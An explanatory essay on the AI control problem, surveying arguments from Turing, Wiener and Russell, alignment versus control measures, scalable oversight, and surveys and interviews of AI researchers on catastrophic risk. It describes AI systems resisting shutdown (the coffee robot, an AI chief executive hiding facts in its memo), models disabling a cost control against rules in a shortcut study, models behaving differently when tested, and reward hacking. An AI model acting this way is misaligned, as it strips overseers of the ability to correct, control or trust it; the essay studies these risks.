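# How AI researchers expect to control highly capable AI systems, and what the available methods can do

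## The question of how people keep control of machines more capable than they are

The control problem is the question of how people keep power over AI systems more capable than they are. It belongs partly to computer science and partly to philosophy, and is nearly as old as the electronic computer.

No single scale of capability covers both machines and people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, notes in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. He concludes that there will be no one moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence. For control, the relevant comparison is between a system and its overseer, meaning the person or AI model that judges its work. A highly capable system, in this sense, outperforms human experts at most of the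 tasks on which its overseers would have to judge it.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, discussed how people might keep control of intelligent machines in two talks in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, he said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May, he mentioned that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments".

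Turing made this remark as a concession rather than a proposal. He said that even if people could keep control this way, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not argue that the switch would work. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

In another passage of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, one that matters more for what came later, Turing responded to Ada Lovelace. She had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century mechanical computer, could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine carries out its orders, but he argued that people can give those orders without knowing what will result, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination.

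The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about this gap between an order and its consequences in 1960, in a passage Russell quotes in Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*. If people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. While machines were stupid, giving one the wrong purpose was a small risk, since people could reset it and try again.

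Russell's own version of the argument starts from the power that human intelligence gives people over the world and over other species. Russell argues that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and so will have to find a way to keep power "forever" over things much more powerful than they are. Power here means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. In this argument, people could lose power to a very competent machine with a badly stated objective, even if the machine were not conscious and had not invented goals of its own.

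The word "forever" makes this a very demanding standard. A safeguard with an independent 99% chance of holding each year has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) asked the question again and answered, "Obviously, we can't." He then asked instead for a problem whose solution people would be certain to be happy with, however well a machine solved it. Much of the dispute is about whether such a problem exists.

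### Two aims that often go under one name

Wiener's warning leaves two ways out. People can make sure of the purpose, or they can keep the ability to interfere.

Alignment, the first way, means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes it as making sure that artificial agents want what we want them to want. Restriction and monitoring, the second way, are meant to prevent serious harm even if a system is misaligned, by limiting what it can do and watching what it does. Some researchers call this "AI control", a term easily confused with the control problem as a whole. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites 2023 work of this kind by Greenblatt and colleagues, who designed protocols meant to hold up against a language model that deliberately tries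 to subvert them.

A bank tries to hire honest cashiers and also puts a time lock on the vault, and it judges the two measures separately. If the vault stayed locked all month, a month without theft is little evidence that the cashiers are honest, and their honesty is no evidence that the lock works. Similarly, when a monitor catches a model sabotaging a task, researchers learn that the monitor can catch that kind of sabotage, but not how to build a model that wouldn't attempt it.

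Rising capability also affects the two aims differently. Restriction depends on those overseeing a system being able to foresee and recognise what it might do, so it weakens as the system's abilities exceed theirs. Alignment would not weaken in that way if people achieved it, but confirming this would be hard because a misaligned system that understood its situation would have a reason to appear aligned.

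To make matters worse, researchers use the word "alignment" for several things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three uses:

- A system is aligned if it reliably does the task that people give it.
- A system is aligned if its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society.
- A system is aligned if it does not steer the world towards outcomes that people do not want, including a takeover.

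Progress on one of these can set back another. Training a language model to make fewer false statements makes it a better assistant, but if the model has bad aims, the training may also make it a more competent adversary. A company that says it has aligned its model may mean only that the model follows instructions well. The control problem is mostly about the possibility of takeover, which a good record of following instructions does not rule out.

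### How a harmless task could lead to resistance

Russell usually uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee to explain why anyone would need to restrain a machine that nobody has given a hostile aim. He set it out in a public exchange with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, which is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

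The robot's only reward comes from delivering the coffee. A person nearby might switch it off first, and the robot has some means of disabling that person. Let *p* be the probability of a switch-off, and let the reward be 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables them. So for any *p* above zero, the robot does better by disabling the person, even without hatred or a survival instinct.

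LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective, and compared the concern to worrying about cars without brakes. The neuroscientist Tony Zador added that attacking people is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent, because people would retaliate. Both replies amount to attaching a penalty to the attack. If disabling the person reduces the robot's payoff by *c*, then the attack is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *c*, and a designer can make the robot safe by making *c* large enough.

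Russell is right about the robot he defined, but LeCun is also right that a robot designed differently would behave differently. They disagree about whether designers can assign the right penalty to every harmful act that a highly capable system might discover. Russell doubted it and pointed to Facebook, which had for a time told its software to maximise clicks. LeCun drew the opposite lesson from the same case, because Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective.

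The coffee robot is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will share certain sub-goals. The usual list includes staying switched on, gaining resources, gathering information, improving one's own abilities and protecting one's present goals from change. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the best-known early statements of the claim, in 2008 and 2012 respectively.

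Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent will not necessarily seek power just because power would help it reach its goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A catastrophe would further require agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad examines leading arguments that agents would do this, both informal and mathematical, and finds that none establishes it.

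Part of his case is that language models understand what people mean far better than the simple programs in the older examples. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is thin evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still do the wrong thing when a task goes badly.

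*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether ten models would take shortcuts in realistic computer work. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. In one task, a model had to preserve another AI system's training run before an automatic cost control ended it. The official route was to save a copy and request an extension, and the shortcut was to disable the control. Across 1,680 runs, the models took such shortcuts 86 times (5.1%), and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the forbidden shortcut could finish the job, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

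These results look more like the coffee robot's behaviour than like a desire for power. The models mostly followed the rules, and they broke them most often when the rules kept them from completing the task. The evidence on frequency therefore favours Thorstad, at least for early-2026 models doing low-stakes work.

Tarsney's formal analysis finds "an element of truth" in instrumental convergence but limited use for prediction, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without already knowing its goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer for those with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, so the earlier reassurance may not apply to them. No one has tested an agent in that position, and trying to would be unwise.

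### When the overseer cannot tell good work from bad

Much of this would matter less if people could check a system's output and reject what is bad. A client who reads no Japanese and pays for an English translation of a Japanese contract can tell whether the English is fluent but not whether it is faithful. If the client rewards fluency, a translator who glosses over the hard clauses will do better than one who struggles to translate them accurately. AI researchers call the equivalent problem reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

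Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers judge or train systems that outperform them. The term's meaning has shifted slightly since it was introduced. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016 as making a limited amount of human oversight sufficient for training, while Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

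The earlier definition describes a shortage of time and the later one a shortage of ability. Spending more money can fix only the shortage of time. A client with too many contracts to read can hire more readers, but no number of readers who don't know Japanese can read a contract written in it. Both shortages arise with AI agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that agents may act faster than a person can review or work outside the reviewer's expertise.

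The client could hire a second translator to check the first. That helps if the second is honest and competent, but the client can't judge that any better than they could for the first. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises this objection to using AI agents to monitor other AI agents. The monitors are subject to the same risks as the agents they watch, and finding a problem does not by itself prevent it.

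But if the two translators can trace their disagreement to the meaning of a single word, the client can settle it with a dictionary. Much research on scalable oversight looks for similar ways to reduce a judgement that the overseer cannot make to one that the overseer can. This research has made progress in limited settings, but as of October 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there was no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

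### The question in late 2026

In 2022 Russell described the language understanding of AI systems as brittle and often parrot-like. By late 2026 AI agents write and deploy software, use the web, carry out long sequences of office work and produce code and experiments for AI research itself. In the autumn OpenAI scrapped a model that it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on a series of lectures that Paul Christiano gave in November. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its foundation, said that AI systems can already detect when people are testing them, and that they adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator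 seems to be looking for. He also thought it possible that AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months.

Researchers tend to give one of a few answers to the control question. Some say people will switch the machine off, give it the right objective, or check its work with the help of other AI systems. Others expect AI to solve the problem itself, or rely on testing systems before release and watching them afterwards. To assess each answer, we need to know what must be true for it to work, what researchers have shown rather than assumed or proposed, and whether they showed it on a toy model like the coffee robot, an AI model of today, or a system that outperforms the people who have to judge it.

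## What surveys of AI researchers have found

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the largest survey on Russell's argument. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI research venues the year before, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported the results in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

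The researchers answered within a year of ChatGPT's release. AI has changed a great deal since then, and some of the researchers have probably changed their minds. Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, that results from a 2024 round were coming soon.

AI Impacts showed each respondent a random selection of the questions, so the number of answers per question ranges from a few hundred to about 2,700.

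### Important and hard, but no more valuable to work on

About 1,300 people read Russell's own 2014 summary of the argument. It combines Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose with Russell's argument that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources (instrumental convergence).

Russell adds that when a system's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it can affect, maximising the objective will often push the other *n* − *k* variables to extreme values. As a result, he writes, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, if a scheduling program's only objective is to minimise delivery times, and each hour of sleep the drivers lose saves a minute on the road, the program will cut their sleep as much as it can.

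In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 41% of respondents said the argument pointed at a very important problem, and 13% said the problem was among the most important in the field. Another 14% thought it was unimportant or not real. On difficulty, 57% thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 13% thought it was easier.

AI Impacts also asked how valuable it was to work on the problem "today", compared to other problems in AI. Of the respondents, 31% said it was more valuable, 30% said less, and 39% said about the same.

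Researchers could have had several reasons for calling the problem very important and unusually hard but giving it no priority. One who expected highly capable systems to be decades away could reasonably think that work on them in 2023 would be wasted, because nobody knew how they would be built. Another might have thought the problem too hard to make progress on, and a third might have thought that other problems in AI were just as important. AI Impacts did not ask for reasons, so we can't tell from the answers which of these views respondents held. The first researcher should have become more interested as AI improved, while the second might still see nothing useful to do.

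The same respondents were much more supportive of safety research in general. About 70% wanted society to give it more priority, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification, policy research and work on long-term existential risks. A respondent could therefore want more safety research without thinking that Russell's problem deserved any special effort.

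Russell's summary combines a claim about badly specified objectives with a claim about self-preservation and resources. A respondent could find the problem important because of the first claim alone, so the 54% figure also does not show that most respondents expected machines to resist control. Many respondents may never have encountered the second claim before, since only about a fifth of the 111 experts in a separate survey had heard of instrumental convergence.

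Answers to another question in the 2023 survey suggest that respondents found the second claim less convincing. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was an even chance or better for every trait except taking actions to attain power.

Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices, meaning that the system would correctly explain its decisions in a way people could understand. This would make oversight much easier, but about 61% of respondents put the chance below 40%, and only 5% put it above 90%. If the majority is right, an overseer who asks a system why it did something will often get an unreliable answer.

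### How the wording changed the estimates of risk

Nearly all respondents gave a probability for an outcome about as bad as human extinction, and most did so in answer to two questions. AI Impacts asked everyone to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad. It also asked each person one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

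| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Advances in AI cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Advances in AI cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

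The third row is the closest to the control problem. Its median was twice as high as the second row's, which is strange because extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by advances in AI, so it can't be more probable.

The median may have doubled because people find an outcome easier to imagine, and so more likely, when the question supplies a cause. But the doubling overstates how much the answers differed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10%. Here it did so because the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%. With groups of this size, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

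The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents in every row gave very high probabilities. Saying that "AI researchers think there is a 16% chance" of catastrophe would be misleading, since the median respondent gave a third of that.

Questions about dates produced much larger inconsistencies. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Even the task question gave different results depending on its form. The 50% point was 17 years away when people named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year.

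The Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" (2025) has a major flaw, but a 2023 study found that the way a question is asked can have a far bigger effect. The study asked college graduates to estimate the chance that AI would lead to human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered with a percentage. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

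In her reply for AI Impacts, Grace argues that AI researchers probably don't behave this way. If they did, their 5% would mean very little. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it is unlikely that all of them meant a tiny number. Grace adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had presumably seen other examples of rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

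These are good reasons to doubt an error by a factor of 750,000, but they don't rule out a factor of five or ten. None of the three extinction questions used the "1 in X" form, so the 2023 survey provides no direct test of its effect on the answers. The 5% is not precise enough to use in a calculation. It is safest to treat it as a sign that many AI researchers could not dismiss the possibility of extinction.

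### What researchers mention when nobody suggests an answer

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded that existential threat was not the main worry for most of these researchers. The risks researchers put first were close to those the public puts first.

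Both surveys could be right, because asking researchers for their greatest worry is different from asking how likely they think extinction is. Suppose a thousand researchers all believe that AI is 90% likely to flood politics with false information and 5% likely to cause human extinction. All thousand might name false information as their greatest worry, even though their median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5%. A journalist could then accurately report either that no AI researchers worry most about extinction or that AI researchers see a one in twenty chance of it.

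An open question records only the first worry that comes to mind, which is more likely to be a harm people can already see. When a survey asks for the probability of a specific outcome, everyone has to consider that outcome, and even people who had no opinion about it beforehand give a number.

The AI Impacts data fit this explanation: when researchers could compare risks, their ratings produced an order much like the one in London. Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 people a list of eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals came seventh and tenth.

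The open answers are still evidence against reading the 5% as a firm belief. A passenger who believed the plane had a one in twenty chance of crashing would not worry mainly about missing a connecting flight. If researchers held their probabilities of catastrophe that firmly, more of them would surely have mentioned it unprompted. Part of the explanation may be that some thought it too far off to worry about. But 55% of those Grace and colleagues asked also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Many respondents seem to have thought catastrophe was possible without being actively worried about it.

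The question about probability is more relevant to the control problem than the open question, because knowing what worries people most doesn't establish whether a system is safe. Answers to the open question are better evidence of what researchers are likely to spend their time on, since few people will work on a problem that few have in mind.

### Who answered, and who refused

Only 15% of the people with working addresses took part in the AI Impacts survey, and the other 85% may have had different opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he argued that asking questions this way promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat.

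In her reply, Grace mostly addresses the opposite worry, that people who already feared AI were especially eager to take part. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered each participant $50 so that people without a strong interest in the subject would also take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Half of the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

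Her best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. This group excludes AI safety enthusiasts, so they can't have produced that figure.

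But it doesn't deal with people like Dietterich, who stayed away because they disliked the questions. Grace thinks there are few of them. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to say why, and two of the twelve who replied said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. She tentatively suggests that such people could make up about 10% of those who don't answer.

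About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Suppose that 10% of the people who did not answer would all have given less than 5%, and that the other 90% resembled the respondents. Then about 53% of the whole group would still give at least 5%, and the median would not fall below 5%. It would fall below 5% if the first group made up about 16% of those who did not answer, and twelve replies are far too few to tell 10% from 16%. However, some people who disliked the survey might have given 5% or more, so this calculation may overstate their effect on the median.

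Differences between other groups are smaller. Women were about two thirds as likely to answer as the average person AI Impacts contacted, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the total. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to answer, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would have lowered the result. Experience made a modest difference. Among people with twenty or more years in their field, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

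The London survey was larger, but Grace considers it weaker. She says that its response rate was 4%, that the people invited were chosen in a way outsiders can't check, and that a fifth of the completed surveys were apparently excluded. Grace is comparing a rival's work with her own, but with a response rate of 4%, unusual respondents could skew the results even more. It would be inconsistent to reject the 5% because of who answered and then rely on the London survey as proof that researchers aren't worried.

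Grace and colleagues also compare their results with those of earlier surveys, which used different samples and different questions:

- In 2019, 524 authors from two of the same conferences gave a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes.
- In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.
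- Also in 2022, AI experts in a forecasting study gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and 88 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 0.38%.

The figures other than the superforecasters' suggest that a substantial minority of AI researchers, and perhaps a majority, think the risk is at least a few per cent.

### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

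The superforecasters' answer is awkward for anyone who relies on AI researchers' predictions, because superforecasters have the best claim to be good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues accept that experts in a subject often predict poorly, and that their own respondents disagreed so widely that most of them must be wrong. They still defend the survey on the grounds that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes fairly accurate, and that policy depends on some guess about the future even when nobody states it.

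Mathematics offers a partial check on such guesses. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports similar disagreement among experts in 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematical problems. One quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. AI's mathematical abilities can change quickly. Grace and colleagues note that an annual review of AI published in April 2024 reported that AI trailed people in competition mathematics, and that three months later Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

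This result shows how quickly a judgement about what AI can't do can go out of date, and that forecasts can underestimate AI progress as well as overestimate it. But one result in a contest for school pupils doesn't show that the forecasts in the survey were too slow. The result also affects how to read the answers on Russell's problem. A respondent who gave the problem no special priority in 2023, because machines that could do every task seemed at least twenty years away, was relying on this kind of forecast.

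The same 2026 review warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, because people who expect AI to achieve little are less likely to make a career of it. That could make the predicted dates too early. It might also make the estimates of risk either too high or too low, since a person who believes in AI's potential may expect both more good and more harm from it. Among respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

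### People who specialise in safety

Specialists in AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security, including leaders of safety organisations, agreed to share their survey answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033.

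The 25% is not directly comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts because the summit question was not limited to AI. The group was also unusual, since nearly everyone who attends a summit on existential security already believes the danger is serious. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had sent them memos defending some of those ideas before polling them.

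*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a sense of how much self-selection can affect survey results. In this experiment at Harvard, people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the talk, their median answer was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. The wording was slightly different, respondents chose from ranges instead of giving a number, and more than two years of progress in AI separated the two surveys. The paper still gives self-selection as a likely part of the explanation.

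Specialists might also give higher figures because they know more. The AI Impacts data offer some support for this: respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. But the difference was small compared with the gap between 5% and 25%, and people can think more about a danger because they already fear it. Opinion surveys can't settle whether specialists are better informed or were just more worried to begin with, because that depends on whether their arguments are good and their methods work.

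### How fast researchers want AI to advance

In 2023, AI researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress, and their preferences may partly reflect how urgent they consider the problem of control. AI Impacts asked 675 of them which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, including 5% who chose "much slower", while 27% preferred the current speed and 38% preferred faster progress. Researchers' answers to a different question, reported by Tech Brew (2025) in April 2025, were more cautious. Four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should.

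In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that warns of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the signatories did not call for a pause but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automated development of AI.

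Unlike a survey, a petition doesn't count the people who read it and did not sign, so it can't show what share of the companies' staff hold this view. Most of the 2023 respondents attributed other people's fears to a misunderstanding of AI research, but these signatories are unlikely to have misunderstood it.

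## The replies researchers give in interviews, and what each assumes

AI Impacts recorded how worried researchers were but not why. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks, and asked for their reasons. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates selected 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The interviewees' median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and Gates used GPT-3 as the example of an impressive AI system.

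Gates put two arguments to most of the researchers, both about an imaginary AI chief executive. In the first, the owner tells the AI to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Nobody yet knows how to turn goals like these into mathematics that a machine can optimise. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that very intelligent machines would "fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", with dangerous results.

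In the second example, people must approve the AI's big plans from a one-page memo. The AI notices that it gets shut down when the memo includes certain facts, so it leaves them out. It can't make a profit once it is off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The argument was that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to make sure "they are not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals". The AI's reasoning is the same as the coffee robot's, but it deceives people instead of using force, so a penalty for attacking people would not prevent this.

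Fifty-five researchers called the first argument valid, and 40 did not. For the second argument, the counts were 55 and 36. The others gave no clear answer.

Both majorities depend on how Gates's team counted people who changed their minds or gave mixed answers. The team counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. But 58 people called the first argument invalid at some point, and 51 said the same of the second. If the team had counted all of these as rejections, at most 37 people would have accepted the first argument and at most 40 the second, so a majority would have rejected each.

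Many of the researchers were probably forming an opinion as they spoke, because only 41% had heard of AI alignment before the interview. Gates's team wrote to most of the interviewees five or six months later, and 42 of the 82 who replied said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

### Differences between subfields, and flaws in the data

Researchers in some subfields were much more sceptical than others. The percentages below are the shares who never called the argument valid.

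| Subfield | Researchers (approximate) | Rejected the argument about objectives | Rejected the argument about shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 11 | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Safety of current systems, and related topics | 17 | 18% | 29% |

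Reinforcement learning researchers train systems with rewards and often see a system find an unwanted way to earn one, which may be why most of them accepted the argument about objectives. However, the groups are small and the labels are unreliable. The table takes its labels from researchers' websites and Google Scholar profiles. When Gates's team used people's own descriptions of their work instead, the share of deep learning researchers who rejected the first argument was 55% rather than 35%.

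Gates also did not ask everyone the same questions. Gates usually did not ask people who had rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment, to avoid frustrating them. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates did not present either of the two arguments to Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher in Toronto who was already worried about AI.

One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates made occasional corrections. Neither worked blind, and nobody systematically checked the results. Gates belonged to the AI alignment community and so had a view on which answers were right.

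The random selection did not produce a random sample, because most people never replied to the invitation. In *Re: "Targeted Outreach to Experienced Researchers"*, Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors had responded, and thought this favoured "friendly, sociable people" with time to spare. Gates was describing eleven interviews run separately from the main academic study of 86. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates chose five of those eleven people because their opinions on safety seemed particularly useful.

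The interviews have so many flaws that they are poor evidence of how common each opinion is. They are much better evidence of what researchers say when someone puts the arguments to them directly, which a survey with fixed answers can't capture.

### Six common replies

Researchers who rejected the arguments gave a fairly small number of reasons. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, which the researchers seldom stated.

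| Reply | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Normal AI development will solve the problem. | Failures appear early, while they are still mild, and the fixes keep working as systems become more capable. |
| Humans are misaligned too. | Whatever limits the harm people do to each other will also limit the harm AI can do. |
| Testing will catch the problem. | A system behaves in use as it does in tests, and testers recognise a dangerous result when they see one. |
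| Nobody will write the objective that way. | Designers can write a safe objective, and training produces a system that pursues it. |
| People or other AI systems will oversee it. | The overseers can tell good work from bad, and AI overseers do not share the faults of the systems they watch. |
| Perfect alignment is not needed. | Small errors in a system's aims cause only small harms, or harms that people can reverse. |

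Gates's team warned that the answers it filed under normal development varied widely. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 said other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Both opinions could be correct without making either argument wrong.

These replies are hard to reconcile, as one anonymous transcript shows. In *Interview with cvgig*, a computational neuroscientist completely agreed with the first argument and found it "very dubious" that a society or even a single company could ever agree on what an AI's objective should be. A few minutes later, after Gates described the misleading memo, the researcher said that the danger was "very dependent on the objective function that you select", and that it seemed ridiculous to have an AI chief executive maximise profit rather than happiness.

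If people can't agree on the right objective, they can't rely on choosing the right one as a safeguard. A kinder objective wouldn't remove the reason for the misleading memo either. An AI whose objective was to maximise happiness couldn't make anyone happy while it was switched off, so it too would gain by hiding facts that might alarm its overseers. The researcher seems to have recognised some of this, and went on to say that simple objectives have "pathological consequences" in large, complex systems.

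The reply about normal development has gained some support since 2022. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which a researcher at Anthropic adapted from an internal document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* goes further and argues that models already follow instructions well in situations unlike those they were trained on. Its author tried to confuse Claude, Anthropic's model, with difficult ethical dilemmas and found that it answered much as a trustworthy person would.

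In 2022 few people had any such evidence, and critics of the reply should take the evidence seriously. But the dilemmas are one person's informal test of a model's answers, not of its behavior over weeks of work. The Anthropic researcher worries mainly about the next kind of training. A company that trains AI agents on very long tasks may end up selecting agents that pursue their own goals, because such agents can also be good at finishing tasks.

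We need experiments on particular methods to learn whether designers can write a safe objective, whether overseers can check a more capable system's work, and whether we can trust tests. The replies about human misalignment and imperfect alignment are more general, and we can judge them largely by their logic.

### Whether human conflict sets a limit on the danger

Some of Gates's interviewees concluded that AI misalignment could be no worse than the misalignment that has always existed among people. Employees steal, officials take bribes and governments start wars, yet humanity has survived.

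The comparison with human societies is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a single misaligned agent must lead to disaster. Societies rely on courts, elections, audits and the threat of retaliation rather than on everyone having good aims, and people could apply many of the same measures to AI systems. The comparison seems fair for systems that are no more capable than a person and have no more access than an ordinary employee.

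It is less fair for highly capable systems, because most of these measures work only when nobody is much more powerful than everyone else. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical response to critics of an earlier paper on existential risk, argues that deterrence might fail for this reason. States keep the peace partly because each fears the damage another could do, but people might have no comparable threat to make against a vastly more powerful AI. The harm people do because of a fault also doesn't show how much harm a more powerful AI with the same fault could do.

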